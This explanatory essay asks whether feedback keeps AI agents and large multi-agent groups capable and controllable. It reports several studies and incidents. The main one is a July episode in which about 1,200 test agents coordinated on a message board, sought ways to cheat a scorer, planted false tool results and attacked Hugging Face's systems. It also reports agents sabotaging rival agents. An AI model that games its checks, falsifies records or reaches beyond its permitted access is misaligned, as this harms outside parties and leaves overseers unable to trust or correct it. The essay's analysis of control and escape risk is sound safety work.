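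Pessimists reply that AI progresses where results are easy to check, because developers can train models on any task that a computer can score. ARC Prize's organisers caution that their closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. TasteVal provides a number after every experiment, and Microsoft's patients answer every question. Where models get no clear answer, as in TASTE, most still score about as well as random guessing.

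Either account could explain the gains in office work. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it trained the model to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. The gains may therefore come mostly from training directly on such work, with rubrics or graders to score it, rather than from habits learned in coding. If so, agents could still become good at most office work, but one field at a time and only as fast as people could build the checks.

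A direct test would take coding tasks that agents already do well and make the feedback worse. In one condition, the agent would get its test results only at the end. In another, it could run the tests only three times. In a third, the harness would reverse 23% or 40% of the verdicts at random. Using the same tasks throughout would rule out differences in subject or difficulty as explanations for the results, and the calculations above show roughly how far any agent's success rate would have to fall.

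If the skill transfers, models trained only on clean feedback should adapt to degraded feedback, for instance by checking their own work more often when results come late or by rerunning a doubtful test. Each new generation should then improve under all the conditions. If gains instead depend on easy verification, newer models should improve much more with clean feedback than under the other conditions, until someone trains them on late or unreliable results.

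Developers could also test for transfer by leaving a whole field out of training. They could take a model that had practised on code and proofs but never on a simulated business, have it run one for a simulated year, and compare it with an earlier model that had the same gap in its training. If the newer model did better, the improvement would be hard to explain except by transfer. Progress in a field before developers have built a simulator or a rubric for it would also be evidence of transfer, while progress only afterwards would be evidence against it.

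The most convincing test of research judgment would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and see which produced the more useful result. It would take about 190 pairs, or 380 projects, to distinguish a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. Baig and colleagues modelled their proposals on those of a four-month fellowship, so with one person per project, the test would take more than 120 years of researchers' time unless agents did most of the work.

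## Whether feedback keeps large groups of agents effective and under control

When one agent in a group makes a mistake, others may build on it. They can repeat a false claim or save it in a shared memory, where later agents treat it as established. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likens this to information cascades in human networks, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the result as a false consensus.

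Whether a false claim keeps spreading through a group depends on how fast it spreads compared with how fast agents correct it. Suppose each agent that accepts the claim convinces R others, on average, before somebody corrects it. With R at 1.2, the number of agents newly convinced each round grows 38-fold in 20 rounds. If a check stops half of those copies, R falls to 0.6, and the claim dies out after convincing an average of 2.5 agents, counting the first. Feedback can therefore stop an error from spreading without catching every copy. But this assumes the check is equally likely to stop each copy, and a claim that passes the check once may pass it every time.

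### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks that ranged from financial research to fixing software bugs. All the agents could use tools and see the results, and each team shared a computing budget meant to equal the single agent's. The last column of the table estimates, from records of the runs, how much errors were amplified compared with a single agent:

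| Organisation | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator that checks the others | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues define that figure as extra work caused by coordination failures. This is puzzling because independent agents never communicate, and the paper reports zero coordination failures for them. The measure also didn't predict success once the researchers controlled for other properties of the teams.

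The independent agents also didn't vote. The harness joined their answers together without comparing them, so their poor results aren't evidence against the kind of voting that let MAKER complete a million steps.

Results varied far more by task than the average suggests. On financial research, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Agents can research a company's filings, news and operations separately, but crafting a wall in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team split that job into looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the wall, though only the crafting needed its own agent.

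Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so their measurements of coordination added almost nothing to the prediction. The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. When the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, teams tended to do worse than it did. The AI models tested all date from 2025 or earlier and the largest teams had nine agents, so the results are a poor guide to groups of thousands.

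A central checker can also become a single point of failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment that corrupted messages between agents in 29,000 runs. Groups without a hierarchy still completed 53% of tasks, because evidence could reach an agent by another path. Hierarchies and sequential chains completed about 3%. In 21% of failures, there was no immediate sign that anything had gone wrong.

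### Why teams fail

Many failures begin before the agents do any work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Cemri and colleagues examined seven systems for running teams of agents. About 42% of failures came from how people had set up the team, for example with unclear roles, and 37% came from agents misunderstanding one another. The rest came from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time.

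*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents can change the same code at the same time. In each of 652 tasks, two agents each added a feature to their own copy of a project and could message each other as they worked. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a working combination about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Their messages reduced conflicts between the two copies but did not raise the success rate. Agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing. The harness combined the copies and ran the tests only after both agents had finished, so each agent could test its own half but got no feedback on whether the halves worked together.

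Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that outside information helped debating agents more than adding agents did. On questions that require combining several facts, letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Pitre and colleagues also compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained errors, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. The largest difference was that a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. The researchers conclude that recovering from errors matters more than avoiding them. That is plausible, although almost by definition, a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to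 recover from an error.

A group can also fail to use what its members know. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups using other models 17–36%, whereas a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a similar loss when pairs of agents worked on tasks that one agent could solve alone. Some agents never asked their partners for the facts they lacked, and others made those facts up.

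Coordination has improved in newer models. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but left most of them unmerged. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by avoiding one another's files, and those running on Sonnet 5 managed to share files as well. Yet every group produced a bad game that was hard to learn and did not run at human speed. The agents could learn from merging whether their code fit together, but they got no feedback on whether the game was fun.

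### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents, roughly a thousand times larger than any that Kim and colleagues tested, solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved in 88 hours that it can if a smooth outside force acts on it. On average, each agent sent about 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens.

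The agents could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI's staff also steered them. The staff gave different groups different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, the staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these to the other groups.

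GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. This showed that the proof is correct, but it happened after the search, so it doesn't explain how the agents kept their errors under control for 88 hours. Running code, reading one another's work and getting new directions from people could all have helped, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects.

The result disproves the claim that large groups must degrade before they can finish a long task. It is weaker evidence of how often they succeed, because OpenAI also set agents to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems and announced no solutions. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been drafting work on a related approach in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work,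 but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from such use helped improve its models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months earlier, OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another on cybersecurity tasks. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one of these agents started a message board on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

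The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. While one agent was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and others passed on parts of their assignments. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting one another's work, though they still had conflicts. Some gave up their chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had also concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would inspect their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the scorer would have accepted those answers. Each run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so the agent never learned whether the answer had been accepted, and the false belief persisted.

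That belief led to most of what followed. The agents spent days trying to find ways to make cheating look legitimate. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. They gained access to the company's systems but did not find a general way past the scorer during the period METR examined.

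Feedback worked well for the attack itself. One agent found a weakness, another reproduced it, and hundreds then switched to exploiting it. METR is less sure whether the collaboration helped overall, because some of it may have distracted the agents from their aims. Its investigators had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some details could be wrong.

### Whether decay would make a group harmless

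If errors accumulate, a large population of agents that escaped human control might lose track of what it was doing and fall apart. This makes the research on failing teams reassuring only if the group gets no outside feedback, nothing repairs its errors, and it falls apart before it does serious harm.

The first premise was false in July, when the agents ran commands, saw the results and reached systems outside the test. It is also unlikely to hold for any group that people have reason to fear, because doing damage requires acting on the world, and actions usually have visible results. For example, an agent that can shut down a server can normally see whether the server still responds. A closed group could do harm only through people or programs that used its output.

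The second premise is partly true. The July agents repaired many technical mistakes because they could test their methods, but they never corrected their belief about the scorer. This fits the evidence that single agents correct only the errors their feedback reveals.

The third premise is the weakest. The attack began less than three days after the first message on the board, and the uncorrected mistake was the main reason for it. Errors can also do damage without any attack. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117.

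Using many agents weakens the third premise further, because a group may need only one success. Suppose 1,200 agents each attempt a 500-step task with a 1% error rate per step and no ability to recover. LeCun's formula gives each agent a 0.7% chance of finishing, so about eight should finish, and they could tell the rest how. This estimate assumes that the agents fail independently. But copies of one model often do the same thing (in one of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code), so the true number could be zero or several hundred.

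Sceptics have a stronger case than this argument suggests, and they don't necessarily find decay reassuring. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that chaining thousands of prompts and carrying out whatever the model suggests is like playing telephone with real actions, and will almost certainly end in a garbled version of the intended goal. He concludes that such systems are dangerous, that companies should stop running them unsupervised and that regulators should constrain them.

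Newport also warns against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable record of its motives, since models sometimes invent plausible explanations for what they do. This caveat weakens METR's account of why agents joined the attack more than its account of what they did. Newport first described the group as a few agents delegating to helpers, but after reading METR's report he added a correction that hundreds had been running separately.

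Readers of Newport's post objected that the agents had pursued specific technical aims for days, which doesn't look like garbling. The agents' aim did shift from solving their tasks to fooling the scorer, as Newport would predict, but they then pursued the new aim persistently and competently.

In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme doubts that groups of agents will become much more intelligent than their members. He suggests that collective stupidity may cancel out collective intelligence, and says that nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger. Kim and colleagues' results somewhat support his view, while the Navier–Stokes proof counts against it, at least for problems with checkable answers. But a group can do harm without being brilliant, as the July agents did when they broke into a company despite failing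 to get past the scorer.

### Means and goals

Feedback can make a group better at something that nobody wanted it to do. Let h be the outcome people want, s the outcome an agent is pursuing and x the outcome it achieves. If differences between outcomes can be measured as distances, then

|x − h| ≤ |x − s| + |s − h|.

Feedback about the effects of actions shrinks the first term on the right, which is how far the agent falls short of its own goal, but doesn't change the second, which is the distance between that goal and what people want. If somebody sets a thermostat to 30 °C in a room that should be at 20 °C, a more accurate thermometer keeps the room closer to 30 °C.

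The main objection to relying on accumulated errors for safety is that a group can find most of the errors that hold it back by testing. Those errors are mostly about means, and results from tests and tools rarely show that the goal itself is wrong. The isolation theorem doesn't support relying on errors either, because it predicts that isolated agents become less safe, not less capable. A group could get plenty of feedback about what works but none about what people value, and the agents in SEABench had a milder form of this problem.

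An agent's goal can also change through contact with other agents. In July, agents set aside their own tasks for the group's. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined because it seemed useful to the group. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that used the board were often already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. Anderson expects uncontrolled groups to drift towards more ambitious goals over time, but notes that this one kept to the modest aim of passing its test.

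Checking each agent separately may miss problems that arise in the group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn that teams of individually aligned agents can still complete unethical or illegal tasks. Anderson gives the example of a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts and gave them to different Claude agents.

Agents' goals can still be corrected, though. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model tested tended to assume that the other agents were obstructing it deliberately, and began sabotaging their work. In many runs, however, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, called a truce and asked for a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never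 settled. More capable models were not consistently more peaceful, because Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. A truce also depends on a person being available to decide, and on the agents accepting the decision.

### Withdrawing feedback

The best reply to the objection is that a group can get feedback only while it has access to the systems it acts on, computers to run on and money to pay for them, and people can withdraw all of these. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Activity had already dropped the day before, when many runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why they ended, but the drop shows how much the group depended on computing power that OpenAI supplied.

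Large groups are also expensive. OpenAI told reporters that the Navier–Stokes effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science. That is about $170,000 an hour, or $17 an hour per agent. Few people could pay for such a group, and a provider should notice one that nobody was paying for. Cost is a weaker safeguard against small groups. At the same rate, the 100 agents that spent 50 hours on the related fluid problem would have cost about $85,000, and prices have been falling.

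If people cut a group of agents off from its environment, it becomes a closed chain and can correct only the errors it can find by reasoning. Any errors that then accumulate result from human control, so they can't substitute for it.

Withdrawal works only if people notice the problem in time. In July, people had less than three days between the first message and the start of the attack, and two more days passed before Hugging Face cut off access. According to Anderson, OpenAI had earlier removed a message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Agents can also find substitutes for what people take away. The July group used computing power that a cloud provider's customer was renting, and OpenAI has reported that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July.

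People also depend on feedback to control agents, and agents can corrupt it. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had planted false tool results while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The false results METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control applies here too, because a falsified record gives overseers less information than they think they have.

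Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects AI companies to mostly succeed in preventing agents from coordinating for long without permission. It says the risk of AI systems taking control from people depends on such coordination.
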